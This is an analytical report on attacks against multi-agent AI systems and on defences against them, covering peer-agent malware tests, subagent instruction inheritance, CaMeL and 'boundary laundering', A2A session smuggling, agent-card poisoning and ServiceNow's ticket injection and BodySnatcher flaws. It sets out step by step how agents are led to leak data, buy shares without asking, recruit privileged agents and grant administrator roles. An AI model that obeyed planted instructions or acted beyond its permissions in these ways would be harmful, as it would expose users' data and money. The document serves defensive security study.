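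Signing is still worth having because it prevents an intruder on the company's network from altering or inventing messages, and it helps investigators work out which agent sent what. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out the same limit for agents' stored memories, where tamper-evident formats can reveal that an entry has changed but not that it is harmful. Similarly, signing an agent card doesn't make the agent's description of itself true.

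### When the request comes from another agent

A validly signed message is especially dangerous if models follow commands from other agents more readily than commands from people or documents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this on 18 models in three ways, using commands that would install malware. In the direct test, the user typed the commands. In the retrieval test, they were hidden in a document in tiny white text. In the peer test, one agent read the document but could not run commands, so it had to send the request to a second agent that could.

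In the paper's current version, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the malware in the direct test, 15 (83.3%) in the retrieval test and all 18 in the peer test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 refused the command when it was in a document but ran it when another agent passed it on.

The 100% doesn't mean that models always obey their peers. Lupinacci and colleagues used six prompts with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model that obeyed only one time in ten would still have an 85% chance of being counted after 18 runs:

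$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

The results for individual prompts are more convincing. The best prompt in the peer test worked on every model, while the best one in the retrieval test worked on 78% of them.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. That may be right, but the set-up allows for more ordinary explanations. The second agent's only job was to execute whatever the first one sent. It also had less reason to be suspicious, because it received the bare command without the pushy language that surrounded it in the document. Separating these explanations would require a person, instead of the first agent, to send the second agent the same bare command. The distinction matters little to someone running such a system, because the malware runs either way and it is common to have one agent read and another execute.

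In a follow-up test on three of the models, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the second agent's general access to the computer with a tool for ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. In the direct and retrieval tests, the attacker could still inject a command by attaching it to the address. In the peer test this failed on all three models, because the second agent picked out the address it needed and ignored the rest. So an extra agent can also block an attack, if its job is narrow enough. But when the researchers built the tool on find, a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the attack worked again on all three.

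### What a new subagent inherits

The agents in these experiments existed before the attack, but some frameworks let an agent create subagents while it works. Each subagent needs instructions and permissions. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined what a subagent receives from its parent, mainly in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent.

The researchers told the main agent to read a certain file aloud whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". Then they had it create a subagent whose only task was to tell jokes about history. When someone wrote "popcorn" to the subagent, it read the file aloud too, including text that the researchers had added after the subagent was created. Nobody had told the subagent about the file, but it had inherited the instruction along with the rest of the main agent's conversation.

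An OpenClaw subagent can also inherit its parent's login profiles and nearly all its tools, including those that run programs. In another test, a subagent made a disguised program executable and set it to start whenever the user logged in. The framework never intervened, although the subagent's original task didn't require running programs.

Each subagent receives a copy of the parent agent's context when it is created, so if a user deletes a hostile instruction from the parent, the instruction remains active in existing subagents. One subagent can also shut down another. Cai and colleagues asked a subagent that reported Bitcoin prices to terminate one that tracked them, and it did. This would be more worrying if the terminated subagent's job were to watch for attacks.

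The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault is in the framework. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a prompt written for its role, so subagents inherit less. Cai and colleagues demonstrate the attacks but report no success rates, so their work shows that inheritance can spread an attack but not how often it would.

They propose fixing a subagent's tools when it is created and never giving it more tools than its parent has. They would also keep a shared log of withdrawn instructions that each subagent checks before acting. Both ideas seem sound, but a third has a gap. It would sort the parent's memory by sensitivity and pass on only what the subagent's role is cleared to see, so a joke-telling subagent would not receive a password. But hostile text often comes from a public web page or an outside email. Sorting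 by sensitivity would mark that text as harmless to share, and every subagent would receive it.

### Labels that follow the data

Blocking both leaks and injections requires two kinds of label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the usual pair: a confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. Information-flow control attaches such labels to data, carries them through each computation and checks them before an action. When a program combines two pieces of data, *a* and *b*, the result gets the label

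$$\ell(\text{result}) = \ell(a) \sqcup \ell(b)$$

where the symbol ⊔ means the more restrictive of the two. Untrusted wins over trusted, and secret wins over public.

In the supplier example, the outsider's PDF would be public and untrusted, and the company's contract would be secret and trusted. A digest of both would therefore be secret and untrusted. One rule could stop secret data from going to outside addresses, which would have blocked EchoLeak. Another could stop untrusted data from changing bank details without a person's approval. Neither rule depends on whether the text looks suspicious, so rewording the attack doesn't help.

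Deciding which labels a language model's output should carry is difficult. An ordinary program's code shows which inputs affect which outputs, but any word in a prompt may affect any word of a model's answer. The cautious solution is to give the answer the most restrictive label of anything in the prompt. But then, once an assistant has read one outside email, everything it writes for the rest of the conversation is labeled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end result a "label explosion", where everything carries every label and the labels stop being useful.

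Looser rules may miss some of an input's influence. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that text can influence an agent's choice of action without any of its words appearing in the result, and that memory and subagents make this influence harder to trace. Its tool, NeuroTaint, searches an agent's records for such influence after the event, so it is more useful for investigating an attack than for stopping one.

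*SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along with messages and retrieved text, and holds back risky final actions, such as sending data outside, if they match a forbidden pattern. A held action goes ahead only if the task needs it and its target is authorised. A model's explanation cannot remove a label, which matters because the attacker may have influenced it.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids much of the label problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. It develops an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program to carry out the task. A second, quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

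In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protection holds when several CaMeL agents work together. In their main example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

1. The orchestrator's planning model writes a program that gets the records from a database agent, has them summarised and asks a notification agent to message Julie.
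2. The database agent returns the records, including the planted instruction. No planning model has seen them so far.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the instruction survives in it.
4. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into its request to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent's planning model reads this request as coming from its user. It writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the details to the attacker.

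The attack succeeded even though every agent followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent treated as untrusted became a trusted instruction for the next. They also prove that if an agent can pass the result of an untrusted tool to another agent as part of a request, then some user's task will expose the second agent's plan to that result. The proof doesn't show how common such tasks are.

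The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of data values. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The notification agent's planning model would receive only something like "send the attached text to Julie", and the program would fetch the text without showing it to the model. The planted sentence might still appear in Julie's message, but it could not make the agent send an extra email.

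This protects the choice of actions better than it protects the content. A false account number in a supplier's PDF would reach the ticket as data unless the company added a rule about bank details. Multi-CaMeL can enforce such rules across agents, but the experiments used none. An attacker can also influence which of the plan's existing branches the program follows. If the plan is to file a ticket whenever a document mentions a missed delivery, a supplier can get a ticket filed by mentioning a missed delivery.

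### The cost in completed tasks

To measure how much the defence reduces task completion, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, by dividing its tools among several agents. The test has 97 ordinary tasks, and they ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

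| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With separate CaMeL agents | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks from 84 to 64 and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded without it. But the test used known attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every frontier model they tried. A defence that doesn't rely on the model's judgement is most useful against attackers who adapt, and this experiment didn't include any.

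GPT-4.1 was far more vulnerable without protection, but adding it also caused a far larger drop in completed tasks, to less than a third of the unprotected number. Stronger models write better plans, so this drop may keep shrinking. Claude Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

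Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent has to plan before it sees any data. An unprotected agent can open a file, find that it needs another and fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its plan already allowed for that step. Better planning will help with some of these tasks, but a request to do whatever a supplier's letter asks is hard to fulfil under any system designed to stop agents from following instructions in the documents they read.

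Other systems make a similar trade-off. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES, which applies labels within a single agent. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods can slow agents down substantially. A company might reasonably reserve this kind of control for agents that can move money or send data outside the company, and accept a higher risk elsewhere.

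Multi-CaMeL's software also inherits a flaw from CaMeL that can leave a value labelled as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it indirectly. The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from one parent, and so excludes agents that communicate as peers or share a memory.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer might justify a less restrictive label. In the financial pipeline, a signature could establish which company submitted a filing, and a rule could then let that filing affect only the analysis of that company. The labels work only if every agent in the chain preserves them. A company can run its own agents on software that enforces this, but if another firm runs one of the agents, the company has to trust that firm to preserve the labels.

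## Session smuggling and false agent cards in the A2A protocol

A company can inspect and change its own agents, but many tasks involve another firm's agents. For example, the purchasing assistant could get a delivery date by asking a freight company's agent. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol that gives agents an agreed way to find each other, log in and exchange messages. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Agents that use A2A don't see each other's prompts, tools or memory, so the purchasing assistant can judge the freight agent only by its messages and its description of itself.

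### One task from start to finish

In A2A's terms, the purchasing assistant is the client and the freight company's agent is the remote agent. The client first downloads the remote agent's card from a standard location on the freight company's website. The card lists the agent's skills, address and any login requirements. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the current version, notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents, so a company that deals with many has to build or buy one.

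The client then decides whether this agent suits the task. Cards describe skills in plain language, with tags and examples, so a language model often makes the choice. In *Safeguarding AI Agents*, Fu, Chen and colleagues reprint the instructions of a sample Google host agent, a client that distributes tasks among several remote agents. Its software downloads each card at start-up and inserts the agents' details into the model's prompt. Text from a stranger can therefore reach the model before the client sends any task.

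If the card asks for an OAuth token, the client's software obtains one and attaches it to each web request without putting it in the prompt. The client's message then usually starts a task, which has an ID and a status such as "working" or "completed". The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also allows the remote agent to answer a simple request without creating a task.

If the freight agent needs to know the destination warehouse, it changes the task's status to "input required" and sends a question. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* reproduces an example from the specification in which a booking agent asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The client's model either answers from information already in its prompt or asks the user. Several such turns may follow before the remote agent returns the result and marks the task as completed. After that, the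 task accepts no more messages.

### What version 1.0 requires and what it leaves open

The table lists the main security rules of A2A version 1.0. Its sources are *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial guide that quotes the specification; *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*; and specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

| Part of the exchange | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | HTTPS for systems in production | The latest encryption standard, and a check of the server's certificate |
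| Login | The remote agent authenticates every request | The method, such as an API key, OAuth token or certificate |
| Card contents | Name, description, version, addresses, capabilities, formats and skills | The company behind the agent, login methods and signatures |
| Card signature | Nothing | Agents may sign their cards, and clients should check any signature they find |

The login rule protects the remote agent by making the client prove its identity. The client identifies the server mainly by its certificate. A2A only recommends that clients check this certificate, but ordinary web software checks it by default.

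A card signature works like the message signatures in Paul and Nandy's pipeline, except that software puts the card into a standard form before signing or checking it. This form fixes the order of the fields and removes extra spaces, so copies with the same content have identical bytes.

However, an impostor could write a new card, sign it with their own key and tell clients where to download the matching public key. The signature would be valid, so Ghumare distinguishes the card's integrity, which a signature protects, from the agent's identity. The client still has to check whether the key belongs to an organisation it trusts.

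An impostor could also delete the card's signature, and a client that checks signatures only when they are present would then have nothing to check. A2A's Python library has a signature-checking function that rejects unsigned cards, but developers have to add it to their clients. According to *Card Signing*, from the agent framework AG2, developers using AG2 also have to turn on signing and checking, which are separate options.

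### Extra turns in a genuine session

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack called agent session smuggling. It exploits the turns in which a remote agent can ask the client for more information. A remote agent that the client has deliberately contacted inserts extra messages between the client's request and the expected answer. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself, and the attack could work in any system where agents remember earlier turns of a conversation and trust each other by default.

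The client in the two demonstrations was a financial assistant that could look up a user's portfolio and profile and buy or sell shares. It delegated news requests to a research assistant, which the researchers had made hostile. The financial assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the research assistant on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to the Japanese edition of the report, Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025). The researchers built both agents with Google's Agent Development Kit, starting from its published examples.

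In one demonstration, a research assistant stole data from a financial assistant. The user asked the financial assistant for their portfolio and profile, then for news about the AI market, and it passed the news request to the research assistant. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, which the financial assistant answered. The log contains 17 entries between the request and the final result. By then, the research assistant had the chat history, the financial assistant's system instructions, and a list of its tools with their technical descriptions.

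In the other demonstration, the user again asked for news, but the research assistant sent back additional "processing requirements", and the financial assistant bought ten shares with the user's money without asking. The research assistant then delivered the news summary as expected. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from the earlier data theft.

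The researchers could see all this because they used a developer interface that displays every internal step. Unit 42 expects that an ordinary chat window would show the user only the final summary, which is plausible, but the demonstrations didn't include one. A real broker would presumably also confirm the purchase, but only after it had gone through.

The attack was a proof of concept, and Unit 42 had not seen it used against anyone. Unit 42 gives no number of attempts or success rate, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often. The result was probably not a fluke, because Lupinacci and colleagues had also found Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to follow instructions from another agent than from a document. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a hostile agent, unlike a document with fixed text, can reword its request after a refusal.

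### Preventing the purchase and the leak

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence. The software that runs the agent would pause before any sensitive action and ask the user to approve it through a fixed dialog box or a push notification. The model must have no influence over this message, or the attacker could use the model to make a share purchase look harmless. This would have given the user a chance to stop the purchase but would not have prevented the data theft, because the financial assistant leaked the data in ordinary replies to questions.

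Another proposal, context grounding, targets both attacks. The client stores the purpose of the original request, compares each message from the remote agent with it, and ends the session if the conversation strays too far. An instruction to buy shares clearly departs from a request for news, but a question about which companies the user has invested in is harder to flag, because an honest research assistant might ask it to select relevant news. Unit 42 reports no tests of this method, so its error rates are unknown.

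Unit 42 also recommends showing users the agent's activity in real time. This would help users who are watching, but most people delegate a task so they don't have to. Signed cards would have made no difference in the demonstrations, because the research assistant was the agent the client was supposed to contact. Unit 42 acknowledges that signatures don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent.

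It might be more reliable to have a separate agent with no tools, no chat history and only the news request talk to the research assistant. That agent couldn't reveal the portfolio or buy shares. But its report to the financial assistant could still contain the attacker's instructions, so the financial assistant would need protection too. A CaMeL-style planner would prevent the unplanned purchase, though it would also struggle with legitimate questions it hadn't planned for.

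### Instructions inside an agent card

A hostile agent can attack through its card, without any conversation, if the card enters the host model's prompt. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* demonstrates this with a simulated hotel-booking service. The host agent had tools to fetch web pages, send data to outside addresses, delegate tasks to other agents and run Python code.

The host downloaded and stored the remote agents' cards before any customer submitted a booking. One card's description contained instructions for the model. A customer submitted a booking with a name, destination, dates and payment card details. The host combined the booking, all the stored cards and the list of tools in one prompt, and prompted the model to choose an agent for the request and list the steps to take. The model produced a plan to send the complete booking to the attacker's address and then pass it to the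 hotel agent as usual. The host's software carried out the plan because both steps used approved tools.

Keysight captured the network traffic at each stage, which is good evidence that the attack worked at least once. But the write-up doesn't name the model or give the number of trials or a success rate. The host was also an easy target, because it copied the card into the prompt word for word and had a tool for sending data to outside addresses. Keysight sells network-testing products, and one of them now lets customers test this attack on a model they choose.

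The hotel scenario doesn't show the attacker's gain very clearly, because a dishonest hotel agent could get much of the same data, such as the guest's name, dates and often payment details, just by accepting the booking. The greater danger is that the host puts every stored card into the prompt, so an instruction in one agent's card might affect a request meant for another agent. The attacker could then steal data without ever being selected for a task. The attacker could also try to use the host's Python tool. Keysight didn't demonstrate either attack, but both follow from the way its host works.

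Signing the card wouldn't help if the attacker wrote and signed it. Keeping descriptions out of the prompt would help, but the model would then have less information for choosing an agent. As with EchoLeak, a list of approved addresses for outgoing data would block the transfer whatever the card contained. The company would have to compile that list itself, because a list generated from the cards would include any address an attacker had put in one.

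### Descriptions that attract work

Cards can also mislead a model without containing any instructions. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording alone affects which agent a model selects. Manipulating a card's wording resembles tool squatting, in which someone registers a tool deceptively or misrepresents what it does. The researchers copied a flight-booking agent's card, gave the copy a different address to represent a malicious agent, and varied the wording. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then selected an agent for each of 106 flight-booking requests.

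| Difference between the two cards | Card the models preferred | How often they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description repeated the same text three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive, the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| Both descriptions had a similar tone | Slightly more positive description | 84% |

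An attacker can't make a competitor describe itself negatively, so the 98% figure has little practical importance. The result for repeated text is more worrying, because anyone can paste a description three times. If the models had chosen between the two cards at random, each card would have received about half the requests. With 212 choices, that share would rarely have varied by more than seven percentage points.

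The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Qiao and colleagues don't report testing two identical cards or changing the order in which the cards appeared. If the models tended to pick the first card, position might explain some of the preference. The tests also cover only one kind of request and two older models. They support the conclusion that wording can influence the choice, but not a prediction of how much traffic a malicious agent could attract.

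Their tests of prompt injection among A2A agents support even less. A root agent running on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, directed other agents that held a secret key or could read files, and the researchers ran each attack five times. A plain request for a sensitive settings file succeeded twice. When they added an assurance that the file was harmless, the request succeeded all five times. If the assurance had no effect and seven of the ten attempts were going to succeed anyway, the chance that all five attempts with the assurance would be among them is

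$$\frac{\binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{2}}{\binom{10}{7}} = \frac{10}{120} \approx 0.083$$

or one in 12. The hostile text also came from the user, not from another agent, so the experiment reveals little about whether agents trust one another too much. Qiao and colleagues themselves describe the set-up as small and local.

### Which checks work against which false agents

Leaving aside attackers who pose as human users, people often use "impersonation" for three faults that need different remedies.

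- **Forged identity:** An attacker copies the freight company's card, changes the address and publishes it under a domain name that differs by one letter. Fu and colleagues call this copying of a legitimate agent "shadowing".
- **False claims:** The freight company's real agent advertises that it can handle customs paperwork, but it can't.
- **Hostile behaviour:** The freight company's real agent logs in normally, then questions the purchasing assistant about other suppliers' prices. Its owner may have intended this, or someone may have broken into its server.

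Unit 42's research assistant belongs under hostile behaviour. So does the agent in Keysight's simulation, which could have used its real name throughout.

| Check | Forged identity | False claims | Hostile behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a certificate check | Stops interception, but not a lookalike domain | No effect | No effect |
| Login | Exposes a false client, but usually not a false remote agent | No effect | Can limit what a hostile client may request |
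| Signed card | Works if the client knows which key to expect | Shows who made the claim | No effect |
| Trusted registry | Works if the client contacts only listed agents | Helps if the registry tests skills | Can remove an agent once someone reports it |

A certificate proves that a server controls a domain, and attackers can get certificates for domains they own, so the connection to a lookalike domain would be properly encrypted. Login may make a forged identity more harmful, because if the purchasing assistant sends an impostor a bearer token meant for the freight company, the impostor can use the token at the real agent until it expires.

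A registry could list each company's correct address and signing key, so that clients could check cards against it. Qiao and colleagues suggest an independent registry that also vets its agents. Vetting could catch an agent that can't do customs paperwork, but it only covers how the agent behaves at the time. In a "rug pull", an agent behaves well until clients rely on it, then turns hostile. Its owner may leave the card unchanged, so the signature stays valid. Fu and colleagues point out that if the owner does change the card, clients find out only when they download it again.

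Pillar Security describes a related weakness, not involving A2A, in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent labelled and commented on proposed code changes through a user account with extensive rights. A comment from that account could also start a second agent with greater privileges, so an outsider who got the first agent to post the right comment could give instructions to the second. Checking the comment's author wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the comment would have come from the trusted account.

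## ServiceNow: one agent enlisting others, and users impersonated by email address

Some business software lets the agents inside one company find and enlist each other without a protocol like A2A. ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use to handle support tickets, hardware orders and other internal requests. Its AI agents were part of Now Assist, which ServiceNow (2026) folded into a new product, Otto, in May 2026. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, published two attacks on these agents. The first, from November 2025, used text in a ticket to make an agent recruit a more capable one, although every login involved was valid. The second, from January 2026, let an outsider act as any user whose email address they knew.

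### How Now Assist agents find each other

Developers usually decide which agents work together by placing them in the same workflow, but Now Assist agents could also get help from outside their workflow. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, an agent that runs into difficulty calls a component named the Orchestrator, which searches for an agent suited to the task. The search happens while the task is running, so no administrator has approved that particular pairing.

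AppOmni lists three conditions for this kind of discovery, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

- The language model has to support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft, and both supported it.
- The agents have to be on the same team. When an administrator published several agents to the same chat channel, the platform put them on one team automatically.
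- The agents have to be discoverable. The platform marked them as discoverable when the administrator published them.

An administrator who published a ticket summariser and a record editor to the same chat window therefore also let the summariser call the editor, perhaps without knowing it.

### A ticket that recruits an agent

Costello used discovery for what AppOmni calls second-order prompt injection. In this form of indirect injection, the attacker stores text in a record, and the text takes effect when another user's agent reads it.

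He tested it with two agents that ServiceNow supplies. One categorises IT incidents and can read and summarise tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, can read, create and update records. He published both to a channel that only an administrator could use, then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack went as follows:

1. The user files a ticket. Its description tells any agent that reads it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for another agent if it can't do so itself.
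2. The administrator asks the categorising agent to process the user's ticket.
3. The agent reads the description and tries to follow it. It can't edit records, so the Orchestrator finds the Record Management agent.
4. The Record Management agent copies the confidential text into the user's ticket.
5. The user opens their own ticket and reads it.

By default, Now Assist agents have the rights of whoever started the conversation. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket and edit the other one, so the platform let the agents do both. The recruited agent's tool ran with the administrator's authority, which makes this a confused deputy made up of two programs. The attacker had to wait for an administrator because, if the attacker had asked the agents for the confidential ticket directly, they would have had only the attacker's rights.

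An attacker may not always have to wait for a privileged user to start the conversation, because a company can make an agent run as an "AI user", a fixed identity that may have more rights than the person calling the agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that the platform passes this identity to the next agent in the chain. If a hostile ticket reached such an agent, its instructions might therefore run with the AI user's rights even if an ordinary user had started the conversation. This follows from the documentation, but AppOmni describes no test of it.

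ServiceNow's prompt injection filter was on throughout Costello's test. In other tests, he got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, on a system that could send email, to send data to an outside address. AppOmni gives no success rates. Nobody is known to have used the attack against a company, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists it as risk research rather than an incident.

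### ServiceNow's position and later changes

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intentional, and ServiceNow clarified its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. ServiceNow has a reasonable case, since the features worked as designed and administrators could change the settings. But an administrator who accepts the defaults hasn't necessarily chosen their combined effect, and AppOmni says that most administrators don't know the components behind discovery exist.

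The platform also had information that could have prevented the attack. In the supplier example, nothing told the agents who had written the PDF, but ServiceNow knew which user owned the ticket. It could have applied the rule that David C relays and lowered the agent's privileges to match the ticket's author. To be safe, the agent would keep only the rights that the administrator and the ticket's author have in common:

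$$R_{\text{agent}} = R_{\text{administrator}} \cap R_{\text{author}}$$

The author had no right to read the confidential ticket, so the agent would have lost that right too. As with the supplier's PDF, the rule could also have blocked the legitimate task. In this case, that would have happened if the author had no right to categorise tickets.

ServiceNow has since added role masking, which takes a similar intersection but replaces the author's rights with a list of roles approved for the agent. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that it arrived in the December 2025 release as a required setting. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* says that it limits the damage from prompt-driven errors and misuse. Role masking should stop a ticket-handling agent from making someone an administrator, because there would be no reason to put the necessary role on that agent's list.

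Role masking would protect less against the copied ticket. A record-management agent ordinarily reads some tickets and edits others, so a list of roles that lets it do its job would probably allow both steps. Masking also doesn't apply to agents that run as AI users. It may not be on everywhere, either, because ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, updated in March 2026, warns that agents inherit all of a user's roles unless a system property is set to true.

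Newly activated ServiceNow systems also block everyone from calling an agent until an administrator specifies who may do so. Companies that upgrade an existing system have to opt in. This block wouldn't have stopped the ticket attack, because the administrator was allowed to call both agents. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* says that customers often mistake these access lists for limits on what an agent can do, when the lists only control who can start it.

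### BodySnatcher: acting as another user

Costello's other attack didn't depend on another user doing anything. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). It began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which companies can connect to Slack, Microsoft Teams or their own bots so that employees can file tickets without logging in to ServiceNow.

When such a bot sends a message, it presents a credential to show that it is genuine. To identify the employee the bot is speaking for, ServiceNow uses account linking, which matches a person on an outside service to a ServiceNow account. In a guide to the chatbot's programming interface, Chen explains that the bot includes the employee's email address in its request, and ServiceNow looks for an account with the same address.

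Email addresses aren't secret, so this relies on the bot having checked who its user is. That can be reasonable. In a sample script in ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, the address comes from the messaging service's reply, not from anything the employee typed. A company's own bot can be equally reliable, as long as nobody else has its credential.

With the Now Assist AI Agents application, ServiceNow added connections for outside AI agents. According to AppOmni, these connections used the same secret on every customer's system. Anyone who knew the secret and an employee's email address could act as that employee at any company where the connections were active. They needed no password or second login factor, even if the company required both for normal logins.

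The impersonation alone had limited uses, because the chatbot followed fixed scripts and sent its replies to a preset address that the attacker didn't control. At most, the attacker could send support staff a message that appeared to come from a trusted colleague, perhaps asking them to create an account for a new contractor, but would never see the answer.

### How agents turned impersonation into control

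AI agents made the flaw much more serious because they could carry out requests that the chatbot's scripts didn't cover. ServiceNow had built an entrance for A2A requests that required a login. Behind it, software converted each request into the chatbot's format and passed it to an internal workflow that started the chosen agent. Costello found that he could request this workflow through the chatbot's interface instead, which bypassed the A2A login. Everything the attacker needed was already in place:

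| What the attacker needed | Why it was available |
|---|---|
| A credential for the connection | Every customer's system had the same one |
| An administrator's identity | An email address was enough |
| A way to start an agent | The workflow could run any active agent the user was allowed to call, even one that nobody had deployed |
| A powerful agent | ServiceNow supplied the same example agent to every customer |
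| Approval for the agent's actions | The attacker could approve them in the administrator's name |

The powerful agent was again the Record Management agent. AppOmni's report on the ticket attack says the agent could edit only tickets and related kinds of record, but the BodySnatcher report says it had a tool that could create records in any table. Acting as the administrator, Costello had the agent create a new user and give that user the administrator role. He then reset the new account's password through the ordinary "Forgot password?" page and logged in.

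AppOmni points out that if a company requires everyone to log in through a central service, an attacker could still complete that last step by having the agent enable direct logins. The attacker could also avoid logging in by having the agent create a new programming interface that gives access to the company's records without a password.

In BodySnatcher, the platform wrongly identified the caller as an administrator, and the agent did what it was supposed to do for one. Costello did not use prompt injection, so a model that recognised every planted instruction would not have stopped the attack.

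### Patches and evidence of use

BodySnatcher affected two applications. The version numbers in the table come from AppOmni. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), starts the affected range of Now Assist AI Agents slightly later, at version 5.0.26.

| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
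| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October, far quicker than the four months Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. The public CVE record followed on 12 January 2026.

The October update may not have reached every customer. ServiceNow's advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, says the update went to "the majority of hosted instances". AppOmni says cloud customers don't need to do anything, but MITRE's record advises customers to install the update if they haven't already, and mentions separate updates for hosted customers with unusual configurations. A company with such a configuration would be wise to check its version numbers.

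ServiceNow rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and classified it as "execution with unnecessary privileges". NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, repeats both and gives no score of its own. The classification describes the overpowered agent fairly well, but not the shared secret and unverified identity that let the attacker in.

No attacker is known to have used BodySnatcher. eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had seen no such attacks, and CISA entered "none" for exploitation on 14 January 2026. ServiceNow could presumably search its own servers for suspicious uses of the shared connections, but would have had less access to systems that customers run themselves.

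BodySnatcher is separate from a flaw that ServiceNow disclosed in June 2026. RH-ISAC's *ServiceNow Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Enabled Unauthorized Customer Data Access* reports that, in that case, someone did query customers' data without logging in. ServiceNow later named security researchers as a likely source of the activity, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform Now Exploited*.

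AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, because it had launched a product to protect ServiceNow agents two months earlier (AppOmni, 2025). Still, few flaws let a stranger become an administrator with only a widely shared secret and an email address.

### Which fixes work against which attack

BodySnatcher was possible because ServiceNow gave every customer the same secret and accepted an email address as proof of identity. Ordinary security practice already forbids both. Fixing these flaws would not stop the ticket attack, because the ticket's author and the administrator had each logged in properly.

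| Fix | Ticket attack | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised execution | The administrator can refuse the action | No effect if the attacker can give the approval |
| Separate agent teams | The ticket can reach fewer agents | No effect, because the attacker names the agent |
| A different secret for each connection | No effect | Works until someone steals the secret |
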